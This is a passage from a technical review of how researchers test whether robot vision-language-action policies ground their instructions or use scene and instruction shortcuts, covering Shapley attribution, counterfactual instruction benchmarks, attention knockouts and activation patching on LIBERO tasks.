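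Hessel and Lee first checked the method on artificial data where the answer depended on the product of the two inputs. A neural network scored 99.0%, while its approximation, which removes interactions between the inputs, scored 53.8%, close to chance. They then tested LXMERT, a transformer, on image questions designed to require both text and image. Removing the interactions lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%, compared with 23.4% for always giving the most common answer. So LXMERT did combine text and image, although their separate contributions accounted for a good part of its accuracy. On seven other tasks that were not designed to require both, removing the interactions often made little or no difference, even for models able to use them.

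Suppose the robot's choice of side in the mug example is scored +1 for left and −1 for right, and the test images include both arrangements of the mugs. For a grounded policy, "red" gives +1 with half of the images and −1 with the other half. Every average is zero, so EMAP's approximation does no better than chance. For a policy that has learned "red means left", the score depends only on the word, so the approximation reproduces it exactly. EMAP would therefore distinguish the two policies, but only because the images include an arrangement where "red means left" is wrong. If the tablecloth always changed with the arrangement, EMAP still could not distinguish grounding from a memorised combination of word and tablecloth.

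EMAP applies to a single output for each pair of inputs. In a rollout, changing the instruction changes the agent's movements and therefore the images it sees, so dividing the credit for a whole run's success requires running the agent again rather than mixing texts and images from a fixed list.

### Dividing the credit over a whole run

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) does this in a simulator to find out when and how much each input matters. It studies OpenVLA-OFT on ten tasks from each of LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Goal suites. The policy's four inputs are the camera facing the table, the wrist camera, proprioception and the instruction.

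They first record one successful run of each task and cut it into phases where the movement changes. For each number in the motor command, scaled by its standard deviation, they compare the average before and after a candidate step:

C = √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · |average before − average after|

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of steps on either side of the change. The strongest change marks a new phase if C is above 5. For example, if the gripper command is −1 for 40 steps and +1 for the next 40, C is √20 · 2, or about 8.9, so closing the gripper starts a new phase. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight actions at a time, and its inputs can change only between plans, so each boundary moves to the nearest multiple of eight steps, such as from step 43 to step 40. Most tasks had four or five phases.

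Each combination of a phase and an input is a block. With five phases and four inputs there are 20 blocks, such as "wrist camera in phase 2". To test a set S of blocks, Kim and Park restart the simulator from the same initial state and replace every input whose block is not in S. The policy sees new images from the altered run, not recordings from the original one, so a mistake in phase 1 has its natural consequences in phase 4. The value v(S) is the probability that the run succeeds, and the Shapley value of a block b is

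φ_b = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain b, and N is the number of blocks. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the blocks in S come before b.

With 20 blocks there are over a million sets, so Kim and Park sample 128 random orders. For each order, they run the task with every input replaced, then restore the blocks one at a time, running the task again after each one. A block scores 1 if restoring it turns failure into success, −1 if it turns success into failure, and 0 otherwise. A block's average score over the 128 orders estimates its Shapley value. The procedure takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for one task and one type of replacement.

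### Which input matters when

The leading input changed at least once between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the Spatial suite, the wrist camera contributed most in the early phases, and proprioception became more important later. In the Object suite, the wrist camera mattered early, and the table camera became more important towards the end. In the Goal suite, the instruction mattered early, followed by the wrist camera and proprioception. This last pattern makes sense because the images reveal the task once the arm is moving.

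The count of 25 tasks probably makes the changes look clearer than they are. Kim and Park let inputs with equal values share the lead, and in 55 of the 92 changes at least one input was in the lead both before and after. The values are also small, averaging at most 0.05 per block in a typical task, where 20 blocks share a total of at most 1. If a block's true value is 0.05, random variation over 128 orders gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.02 or more. Kim and Park tested their sampling on artificial games with known answers and found an average error below 0.03. That is accurate enough to identify the most important blocks, but the lead could still change by chance between two inputs with similar values.

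They checked the rankings with deletion and insertion tests. In the deletion test, they replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured how much success the policy lost. In the insertion test, they kept only the highest-ranked blocks, replaced the rest, and measured how much success returned. A good ranking should score high on both. They compared their method with four others, including within-phase Shapley, which calculates values for one phase at a time with all other phases intact, and immediate action sensitivity, which ranks blocks by how much changing the input changes the next action, without running the task.

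| Ranking method | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Within-phase Shapley | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate action sensitivity | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA's advantage over immediate action sensitivity is statistically clear on both tests. An input can change the next movement a lot without affecting whether the robot finishes the task, and vice versa, so rerunning the task provides information that a single-step measure lacks. Leave-one-out does nearly as well as IMPACT-VLA on deletion, with no clear difference between them, as might be expected since it ranks blocks by the effect of deleting them. It does much worse on insertion, where a block has to be useful while most of the others are missing. All the insertion scores are low because five intact blocks out of about 20 are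 rarely enough to complete a task.

Kim and Park found no clear difference between their method and within-phase Shapley on either test, so the one that needs less computation may be good enough for ranking the blocks. Dividing the run into phases also helped only modestly in finding the single most important input. Replacing the input their method ranked first lowered success by 0.948, compared with 0.915 for the input chosen by Shapley values without phases.

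Kim and Park repeated the attribution with four replacements for the camera images: the average image of the suite, plain grey, a blurred version of the current image, and random noise. The rank correlation between the resulting values ranged from 0.734 to 0.816, where 1 means identical rankings, and the three most important blocks were mostly the same. They therefore recommend trusting the order of the blocks more than the size of their values. The agreement is weaker evidence about language, because the paper describes only one replacement for the instruction, an empty string, and only one for proprioception, its average value. If the empty string disturbs the policy in some unusual way, all four versions would share the error.

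### When a later input makes up for an earlier one

Kim and Park cannot tell from the Shapley values of single blocks whether two blocks are redundant, so they also estimate the interaction between an early block i and a later block j. They use the same four-term formula as for vision and language and average it over different sets of other intact blocks. The strongest positive interaction was between early wrist-camera images and later proprioception, so each contributed more when the other was present. About 31% of the pairs had a negative interaction.

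Among these negative pairs, restoring the later block raised success by 0.025 on average when the early block was intact and by 0.082 when it was missing. Kim and Park highlight this as a 3.3-fold increase, but rearranging the formula shows that it follows at least partly from how they chose the pairs:

I(i, j) = [v(i, j) − v(i)] − [v(j) − v(∅)]

The first bracket is the gain from the later block when the early block is present, and the second is the gain when the early block is absent. The interaction is negative when the second gain is larger. The test on new combinations of the other blocks is more convincing. The average interaction in that test was −0.066 for pairs selected as redundant, +0.182 for pairs selected as complementary and +0.006 for control pairs, so redundancy between phases seems real but weaker and less consistent than complementarity.

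A later input can compensate without returning the arm to its original path. For the redundant pairs, replacing the early block initially moved the gripper 2.4 cm from its path in the successful run, and the distance grew to 10.5 cm. Yet in 62.5% of the redundant cases examined for recovery, the later input helped preserve success without bringing the arm back. A method that compared only the movements would have counted these runs as damaged.

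The experiments cover one policy in one simulator, with one initial state and one successful run to define the phases of each task, so they cannot show which input causes a typical failure. The phase boundaries also stay at the same time steps in every altered run. If grey images at the start delay the arm, it may still be reaching for a bowl when the carrying phase begins, and the credit for seeing the bowl then goes to the wrong phase.

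## Giving the agent an instruction and a scene that disagree

Blanking an input could not distinguish the robot that looks for the red mug from the one that learned "red means left", because the camera and the instruction matter as much to one robot as to the other. Swapping the mugs distinguishes them in a single run. A conflict test like this keeps every input intact and realistic, but pairs a scene with an instruction for which grounding and the shortcuts would lead to different movements. In the training scenes, they all lead to the same movement. Gerigk and colleagues built such conflicts around a camera viewpoint that they had tied to the task themselves. Other researchers have built them around regularities that LIBERO already contained.

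### What each rule predicts

Suppose a policy has learned to put alphabet soup in a basket, and the soup was always in the same place during training. A researcher can ask for the milk without changing the scene, or move the soup and still ask for it. The table lists where the arm should go first under each rule.

| Rule | Same scene, request for another object | Same request, object moved |
|---|---|---|
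| Scene shortcut | To the scene's original target | To the object's old place |
| Instruction shortcut | To the requested object's place in training | To the object's old place |
| Grounding | To the requested object | To the object's new place |

As with the mugs, the new request is needed to separate the two shortcuts. The test has three distinct outcomes only if the requested object is away from its usual place and the scene's original target is not in that place. LIBERO's Goal suite fails the first condition because its objects are always arranged the same way. In the Object suite, as Zhang and colleagues explain, every requested object stood in one of only two positions in training. If the soup and the milk share a position, a policy asked for the milk in the soup's scene will go to the soup under either shortcut.

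These predictions concern where the arm goes, which task success measures poorly. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in the Spatial suite, SmolVLA grasped the right object first in 88.8% of runs but never completed the task. Across the Goal and Spatial suites, no method they tried succeeded at six of the twenty altered tasks, although π0.5 reached the target in at least 60% of runs on five of those six. A policy can also make a wrong first choice and recover. With objects moved 20 to 30 cm in the Goal suite, π0.5 grasped the right object first in 55.0% of runs and completed the task in 57.5%.

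Zhang and colleagues therefore report a reach rate, the share of runs in which the gripper first closes on the requested object, or first touches it if the task needs no grasp. Failed runs become useful too, because researchers can compare where the gripper closed with where each rule predicts it would close.

### A new request in a familiar scene

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote new requests for LIBERO's scenes to create LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), which has 50 tasks in four suites. In CF-Spatial (15 tasks), the target is an object that was only background in the original task. In CF-Object (10), the target is a different object from the usual one, and CF-Long (10) applies the same change to longer tasks. In CF-OOD (15), the target is an object that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

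Their grounding rate is the share of runs in which the gripper touches the requested object, whether or not the run succeeds. They also count how often the gripper touches the target of the scene's original task. The table gives average percentages over the four suites, with 50 runs per task.

| Model | Touched requested object | Touched original target | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
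|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

On average, all four models went to the original target in more than half of their runs, but results varied widely between suites. π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of runs in CF-Spatial and 6.0% in CF-Object. X-VLA leads mainly because of CF-Long, where it completed 47.6% of the tasks, compared with at most 4.4% in any other suite.

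An arm can touch both objects in one run, so the two contact rates can add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues repeated three of the suites with π0.5 and counted only the first grasp or contact. Their reach rates were 30.3%, 7.4% and 15.5%, compared with Fang and colleagues' grounding rates of 39.3%, 11.4% and 20.7%. The success rates in the two studies differed by less than half a percentage point, so the reach rates are probably lower because they exclude late or accidental contacts.

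Fang and colleagues attribute the failures to a vision shortcut, their term for the scene shortcut. The contact rates alone do not establish this for CF-Object. The original suite has only two target positions, so a policy with an instruction shortcut may also go to the original target on some requests.

They also removed the original target from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same requests. Contact with the requested object rose from 6.8% to 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 70.9% to 92.7% for π0 and from 39.3% to 68.5% for π0.5. The familiar object seems to attract the arm, but part of the rise could occur because an arm moving over a table with fewer objects is more likely to touch the right one. OpenVLA-OFT still missed the requested object in about two-thirds of runs when its usual target was gone, so competition from that target was not its only problem.

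Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm, using 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two alternatives. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, the arm reached for the correct can in 29 of 30 trials, even though Coke was the usual target in training. With three identical cups, it took the middle one, again the usual target, in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left cup and 7 of 10 when asked for the right. Both scenes had the same amount of training data, so π0.5 seems to have had more trouble with spatial relations than with names. It also repeated whole sequences. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, it often added the banana when the instruction mentioned only the apple.

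In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) examined which parts of a request cause failures by writing 59 new tasks that start from the same states as original LIBERO tasks. π0.5 completed 93.8% of runs on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of runs when the request named a different object, 31.7% when the request was to open a drawer, and 11.0% when a spatial description picked out the other of two identical bowls. When only the destination changed, it failed in all 260 runs.

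Hou and Zhao go too far in concluding that π0.5 almost completely ignores descriptions of the destination. The model completed 97.0% of runs on the original Goal tasks, which include putting the same bowl on a plate and on a stove, so it can use the destination when the demonstrations cover it. Of the 260 failed runs, 240 were in the Spatial suite, where every demonstration ended with a bowl on a plate. Hou and Zhao also recorded only success, so it is unclear whether the arm carried the bowl to the plate or failed earlier. Their comparison between models is even weaker, because in their tests π0 completed only 48.3% of runs on the original tasks, compared with 94.2% in published results. Its 8.6% on the new tasks may therefore partly reflect a poor set-up.

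### Telling the two shortcuts apart

*LIBERO-PRO* includes both kinds of conflict. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the official protocol applies four kinds of change (object, position, semantic and task) to four suites of ten tasks. The position change swaps the requested object with another one and keeps the instruction. The task change keeps the scene and requests another object in it. *LIBERO-PRO* concludes that scores above 90% on the original tasks largely reflect memorised mappings. But a policy could have memorised which movement goes with the scene or which goes with the instruction.

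Zhang and colleagues tested which of the three rules the agent follows, using five tasks from the Object suite. For the new requests, they chose only scenes in which each rule predicts a different place. The table gives the number of runs in which the gripper first closed at each place.

| Model | Runs | Scene's original target | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
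| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly relied on the scene shortcut, and the other three mostly relied on the instruction shortcut. In the moved-object test, the five models other than π0.5 behaved alike, closing the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 runs and never on the requested object. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 runs and reached the object in 42. In 14 of those 42, the object had moved to the suite's other target position, where the arm might have gone anyway, which leaves 28 clear cases.

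The high counts for one place are strong evidence that the policies were not merely confused by an unfamiliar arrangement, since confused policies would have closed their grippers all over the table. But the policies do not all follow the same rule. SmolVLA took the instruction shortcut in 30 runs, and π0.5 took the scene shortcut in 36. It is also unclear why π0.5 reached the requested object in only 2 runs after a new request but in 42 after a move, since the object was away from its usual place in both tests.

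The 2 successful reaches suggest another reading of Hou and Zhao's results in *LangGap*, where π0.5 completed 37.7% of runs on the new tasks in the Object suite. Hou and Zhao suspect that π0.5 succeeds when a new request happens to match a pattern from training. They aimed to include every feasible request, whereas Zhang and colleagues left out requests for objects that stood in their usual places. Much of π0.5's success in *LangGap* could therefore come from reaching for a location learned in training that happened to be right.

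How far an object is moved also matters. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects from the Goal suite to six new places each and left the old places empty, so that no other object there could attract the arm. The table gives reach rates in percent.

| Model | Under 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 24.0 |
| π0-FAST | 80.0 | 50.0 | 3.0 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
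| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| TurboVLA | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an arm moving toward a familiar place can use nearby visual information to adjust its movement, even if the policy cannot reliably find the named object in the whole image. A test with small displacements can therefore make a policy with an instruction shortcut look grounded. The choice of suite can also make such a policy look grounded. When the Position change was applied to all ten tasks of each suite, OpenVLA-OFT reached the target in 0.2% of runs in Object, 29.6% in Goal and 85.4% in Spatial.

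### When training scenes allow many tasks

The policies in these tests had learned from LIBERO demonstrations, in which the scene often settles the task. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, changed the training data as well, giving each scene several possible tasks. They measure this with scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task T that remains once the initial scene S is known:

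H(T | S) = −Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

If every task has the same number of demonstrations, this simplifies to Σ_s (K_s / K) log₂ K_s, where K_s is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six scene set-ups. Four set-ups with 16 tasks each, one with 7 and one with 4 give the published figure of 3.782 bits, although the paper lists an extra set-up with 16. LIBERO's four main suites together have 0.880 bits. Nearly all of this comes from the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene and make up a quarter of the total, so they contribute (log₂ 10) / 4, or 0.83 bits.

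Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on 3,750 demonstrations and tested them at four levels. L0 repeats the training conditions. L1 swaps the objects' positions but keeps the instruction, L2 keeps the layout but combines familiar words into a new instruction, and L3 makes both changes. An Intent score measures whether the policy goes for the right object, place or step, and an Execution score measures whether it completes that step. A fifth of the Intent score depends on stopping once the task is done, so it is a broader measure than the reach rate.

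The table gives Intent scores in percent for two of the four scene families. In one, the instruction identifies one of several similar objects by its position relative to others, as in "to the left of". In the other, it identifies an object by colour, size or shape.

| Scene family and policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations: π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| Relations: π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
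| Relations: π0.5 with an empty instruction | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Attributes: π0 | 95.6 | 77.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| Attributes: π0.5 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Attributes: π0.5 with an empty instruction | 16.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 19.3 |

With an empty instruction, π0.5 fell from almost perfect scores to about 16% at L0, so it did not act on vision alone. Yet it did far worse when the layout or the wording changed. High scene entropy makes the instruction necessary, but a policy can still treat each sentence as a label for one movement, as in LIBERO's Goal suite. That would explain π0's fall from 98.2% to 0.0% in the relation scenes.

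The results in the attribute scenes are more encouraging. Both policies still scored 77.5% when objects swapped places, so they must often have followed the described object to its new position. Even π0 did so, although it never reached a moved object in Zhang and colleagues' test on the Object suite. The robots, distances and scores differ between the two studies, but the contrast suggests that even a model with a strong instruction shortcut can learn some grounding from other data. New combinations of words were harder. At L2 in the attribute scenes, π0.5 scored 32.4%, not much better than its 23.1% with no instruction.

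The other policies had similar trouble, including two that predict future images as well as actions. One of them, FastWAM, fell from 83.1% to 0.0% when objects swapped places in the relation scenes. Doubling the number of demonstrations per task for π0.5 in the attribute scenes helped only a little, leaving a gap of about 55 points between L0 and L2. Using five wordings per instruction instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0%, but the L2 score hardly changed.

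### Vision alone, or recalled movements?

Lian and colleagues argue that standard training often produces a policy that effectively relies on vision alone. Hou and Zhao likewise write that current models largely ignore their instructions. Other researchers, whose work Zhang and colleagues review, argue that the policy uses the instruction to retrieve a memorised movement, then adjusts that movement using the camera. Each description fits some policies.

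In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT behaved like a vision-only policy. It went to the same place whatever the request and, as Grant and colleagues had found, hardly needed an instruction to succeed. π0 did use language. It changed its destination with the request in 197 of 200 runs, and in Fang and colleagues' tests it succeeded only 26.8% of the time in the Object suite without an instruction. Its average success over four suites in those tests fell from 94.2% to 18.5% without language, which contradicts Fang and colleagues' statement that all the models they tested retain high performance without it.

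π0.5 is harder to classify. Its 36 runs to the scene's target and 157 to the recalled place show that both shortcuts can exist in one policy. Without an instruction, it succeeded in 56.6% of runs in the Object suite in Fang and colleagues' test, but in only 22% in the test by Grant and colleagues. The result may therefore depend on details such as how the researchers removed the instruction.

In Xie and Alanwar's tests, OpenVLA-OFT followed nearly every instruction in the Goal suite, perhaps by recalling one movement for each sentence. The same policy could therefore use the scene as a shortcut when the scene identifies the task, and the instruction when it doesn't.

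### What the destination leaves open

A policy can reach the correct destination without grounding, either because the object is close to its old place or in another target's usual place, or by luck. π0.5's scores with an empty instruction give an idea of how much luck contributes, and they are well above zero in most of RoboFollow's tests.

A wrong destination also doesn't show whether the policy found the named object. In the moved-object test, π0 and π0.5 both usually returned to the object's old place, but Zhang and colleagues had found that only π0.5's attention still followed the object.

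Guo and colleagues tried to test perception separately from action by asking the backbones 20 questions about the objects, colours and spatial relations in the attribute scenes. π0.5's fine-tuned backbone answered 3 correctly, and about half of the runs in those cases still ended in the wrong movement. A newer backbone, Qwen3-VL, answered 19 correctly, but a policy they trained on top of it had an Intent score of 67.9% in the training conditions and 6.3% when objects swapped places.

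A model that can describe a scene may therefore still send the arm to the wrong object, but the experiment does not show where the information was lost. Qwen3-VL was given the quiz before it was trained on robot data, and that training may have damaged what it had learned earlier. A low quiz score is also hard to interpret. PaliGemma, the original backbone of π0.5, answered only 1 of the 20 questions, although its attention also follows a named object to a new place.

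## Blocking and swapping information inside the network

A policy that sends the arm to where an object used to be may have failed to locate the object, or located it and sent the arm elsewhere anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers keep the image and instruction fixed and change how information flows between them inside the network.

### Cutting a route and copying a state

Tokens in a transformer read from one another through attention. The weight that token i gives to token j is

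a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

where the score s_ij measures how well a "query" vector computed from token i matches a "key" vector computed from token j. Each token also has a "value" vector, and token i receives the average of these, weighted by a_ij. For an attention knockout, researchers choose some pairs of tokens and set their scores to minus infinity before computing the weights. The weights of those pairs become zero, and the others grow so that they still add up to 1. If an action token gives 50% of its attention to the image, 30% to the instruction and 20% to other actions, blocking the instruction changes the split to 71%, 0% and 29%.

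An empty instruction removes the words for every token, while a knockout blocks them only for the tokens that researchers choose. A knockout therefore measures the contribution of one route through the network rather than that of the whole input. Like a grey image, however, a blocked route never occurred in training and may disrupt the policy in other ways.

In activation patching, researchers run the policy twice, with different instructions or scenes. They copy some of the internal vectors, or activations, from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and let the recipient finish its computation. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, measure the effect as

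E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

Here τ_o is the recipient's original path, τ_patch is its path after the patch, and τ_ref is its path when the instruction is for the other object in the same scene. All runs use the same random numbers for flow matching, so any difference between τ_o and τ_patch comes from the patch. As an example that uses only the end of the path, suppose the other object is 20 cm to the left and the patch moves the gripper 7 cm left and 5 cm forward. Then E is (7 × 20 + 5 × 0) / 20² = 0.35. An E of 1 means the patch moved the gripper as far toward the other object as changing the instruction would. The 5 cm forward does not affect E, so a patch can disturb the arm badly and still have an E near zero.

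*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods as complementary because a knockout tests whether a route is necessary, while patching tests whether the copied information is sufficient.

### How π0.5 finds an object and misses it

Zhang and colleagues first measured name attention, which is the attention from the tokens of an object's name to each part of the main camera's image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's name attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. For eight other objects, the new positions received 4% to 39%, and the old ones kept at most 2%. Averaged over all nine objects, the parts of the image showing the moved object received 6.4 times the image's average attention after fine-tuning on LIBERO. When the instruction named something else in the scene, the same parts received only 1.3 times the average, so the attention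 depended on the name and not just on how conspicuous the object was. The arm still went to the old position in most runs.

Name attention alone doesn't show whether the object's location affects the action. It also measures how words attend to the image, while the grounding pathway requires image tokens to attend to the words. To check whether they do, Zhang and colleagues replaced the object's name with another and measured how much each image token's keys changed. In π0.5, the keys of tokens on the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those of tokens showing neither object. In π0, they changed only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much.

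The researchers then blocked each pathway. The grounding cut stops image tokens from reading the instruction, and the direct cut stops action tokens from reading it. They repeated the moved-object test on the same five tasks, with 40 runs per task. The table gives the number of runs, out of 200, in which the gripper first closed at each place.

| Policy and cut | Moved object | Its old place | The suite's other target place | Elsewhere |
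|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no cut | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 |
| π0.5, grounding cut | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 |
| π0.5, direct cut | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 |
| π0.5, both cuts | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 |
| π0, no cut | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0, grounding cut | 0 | 126 | 72 | 2 |
| π0, direct cut | 0 | 198 | 0 | 2 |
| π0, both cuts | 2 | 128 | 69 | 1 |

The first column doesn't count reaches in the two tasks where the requested object had moved to the suite's other target place, but the total of 200 runs includes those tasks. Only 120 runs could therefore count as reaches, and among those the direct cut raised the rate from 24% to 53%.

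The grounding cut removed all 29 reaches, which would have been unchanged if π0.5 had located the object but made no use of its location. General damage to the policy is unlikely to explain this, because the arm went to the old place about as often as before. In the original scenes, a policy with the same cut still reached the object in 213 of 250 runs, and most of the failures came from one task.

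Cutting the direct pathway had the opposite effect, raising the number of reaches from 29 to 64 and completed tasks from 15 to 81. Damage could hardly have caused this improvement. With both pathways cut, there were only 4 reaches, so nearly all the additional reaches depended on the grounding pathway. Zhang and colleagues conclude that grounding already influences π0.5's actions but that an instruction shortcut on the direct pathway often overrides it.

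In the original scenes, π0.5 with the direct cut reached the object in 199 of 200 runs. The object was where it had been in training, so both pathways favoured the same destination and removing either one usually made little difference. Leave-one-out scores miss this redundancy. Testing the knockout only on familiar scenes would have made the direct pathway seem almost unimportant.

One experiment tested what the direct pathway carries by having action tokens read a different instruction from the one image tokens read. In the alphabet soup task, the arm went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 runs when action tokens read the soup instruction, and in 9 when they read another instruction or none. In the orange juice task, the arm went to another object's training place in 16 of 50 runs when action tokens read that object's instruction, but never when they read the orange juice instruction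 or none. These results cover only two tasks, but they connect the direct pathway to specific remembered places.

The shortcut extends beyond the object's name. Blocking only the name from action tokens left 30 reaches, almost the same as with no blocking. Blocking only the name from image tokens reduced the reaches to 0. In π0.5, the tokens of an instruction can attend to one another, so those for other words may have picked up enough information to identify the task.

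The instruction shortcut also cannot explain every return to the old place. With both cuts, the instruction cannot reach the action tokens, yet the arm still went to the old place in 86 runs and to the suite's other target place in 74. The rest of the scene, or a habit of going to one of these two places, must also influence where the arm goes.

π0 differs because it seems to have no usable grounding for the direct cut to release. Its name attention on moved objects was 0.79 times the image average, and with the direct cut it still went to the old place in 198 runs. The grounding cut reduced that number to 126. In π0, image tokens that have read the instruction therefore seem to help send the arm to the remembered place. The name "grounding pathway" describes what this route does in π0.5, and the same connections can carry a shortcut in another policy.

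### The same cut in other networks

Shi and colleagues applied similar knockouts to π0.5 and OpenVLA, but in the original LIBERO scenes. The table gives success rates in percent, from 200 runs per suite.

| Policy and blocked attention | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| π0.5, between images and text | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, actions reading text | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 39.0 |
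| π0.5, both of the above | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5, actions reading images | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, none | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| OpenVLA, actions reading text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, actions reading images | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 1.0 |

They conclude that a route from vision to action dominates π0.5 and limits the role of language, but the results on the Goal suite suggest otherwise. The scene in that suite does not identify the task, yet π0.5 succeeded in 96.5% of runs when its action tokens could not read the instruction directly, so it must still have used the instruction. When images and text could not exchange information, success fell to 11.5%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks. The instruction had mainly been reaching the action through the image tokens, and a score that counts those tokens as vision would miss its influence.

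In the Long suite, π0.5 failed every run when images and text could not exchange information, but succeeded in 71.5% of runs when action tokens were also blocked from reading the text. The second block cannot have supplied missing information, so the text tokens had probably taken on unusual values without the images, and reading them disrupted the actions. The failures under the first block alone are therefore poor evidence that the Long suite requires images and text to interact.

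Success in the Long suite fell from 93.5% to 39.0% when Shi and colleagues blocked all the text from the action tokens, including a start marker and a newline as well as the instruction. When they blocked only the instruction, average success over the four suites fell by 1.3 points, compared with nearly 14 when they blocked all the text. Most of the drop in the Long suite therefore seems to come from blocking the start marker and newline.

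OpenVLA's complete failure without access to the text does not mean that it follows instructions better, because blocking the text tokens removes visual information along with the words. The image tokens come before the text, and each token receives information only from earlier ones, so the image tokens can never contain the instruction. The text tokens can receive information from the images, which makes them a natural place for the two to combine.

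Patching confirms that where a network holds such information depends on its design. Swann and colleagues studied π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, in which image tokens also cannot read the instruction. In early and middle layers, the token for the object's name determined which object the arm chose. In later layers, other text tokens carried information about where to reach, and in π0.5 image tokens carried some of it too. Zhang and colleagues' direct pathway may therefore transmit an object's current location as well as its remembered one, and the direct cut measures only the net effect.

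Swann and colleagues also found that each action expert gets most of the relevant information from a few neighbouring layers of the backbone. In π0.5, patching one layer's connection produced an E of just over 0.35 at best, while patching three neighbouring layers produced more than 0.7. They measured this only at the first step of a run, but success rates over whole runs support the result. A MolmoBot policy that they trained with 3 of its 36 connections succeeded in 46.7% of runs, and the original in 46.9%. When they kept only one connection and gave the policy the same additional training, it succeeded in 44.5% of runs if the connection was to a layer in the important group and 17.8% if it was to an earlier layer.

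### When a visual cue takes over

A knockout can also show at which layer a shortcut begins to affect the action. Gerigk and colleagues did this for policies they trained on two tasks, A and B, each with its own camera viewpoint. They developed the action margin to measure the shortcut without running the robot.

Let h be the average of the action tokens' vectors in the final layer, after scaling each dimension. The researchers compute h for the first image of every training run and average it for each of the two training combinations. This gives one reference point for task A with viewpoint A, and another for task B with viewpoint B. They then pair the instruction for A with viewpoint B, and vice versa. One reference point, c_task, now matches the instruction, and the other, c_cue, matches the viewpoint. The action margin is

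m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The margin m is +1 when h coincides with c_cue, the reference point for the viewpoint, and −1 when h coincides with c_task, the reference point for the instruction. If the reference points are 4 units apart and h is 3 units from c_task and 1 from c_cue, m is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5.

Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, policies with a higher margin usually took the shortcut more often. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.83. If there were no ties, this would mean that the two measures ranked about 92% of pairs in the same order. The 21 points are not independent, because they include the same models at three viewpoint differences, but the correlation is strong enough to make the margin useful for screening policies.

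For the knockout, Gerigk and colleagues blocked action tokens from reading one source at one layer, such as images or language, and calculated

Δm = m_full − m_knockout

A positive value means that the source had been moving the action towards the viewpoint's task, and a negative value means towards the instructed task. In π0, SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA, images moved the action towards the viewpoint's task in early layers. In later layers, language and the exchange between action tokens could reverse this. The reversal was strongest in SmolVLA, the only one of the three that never took the shortcut at the largest viewpoint difference. In the policies prone to the shortcut, the later effects only weakly favoured the instructed task, or even favoured the viewpoint's task. The models therefore differ more in how later layers process the viewpoint cue than in whether the cue enters.

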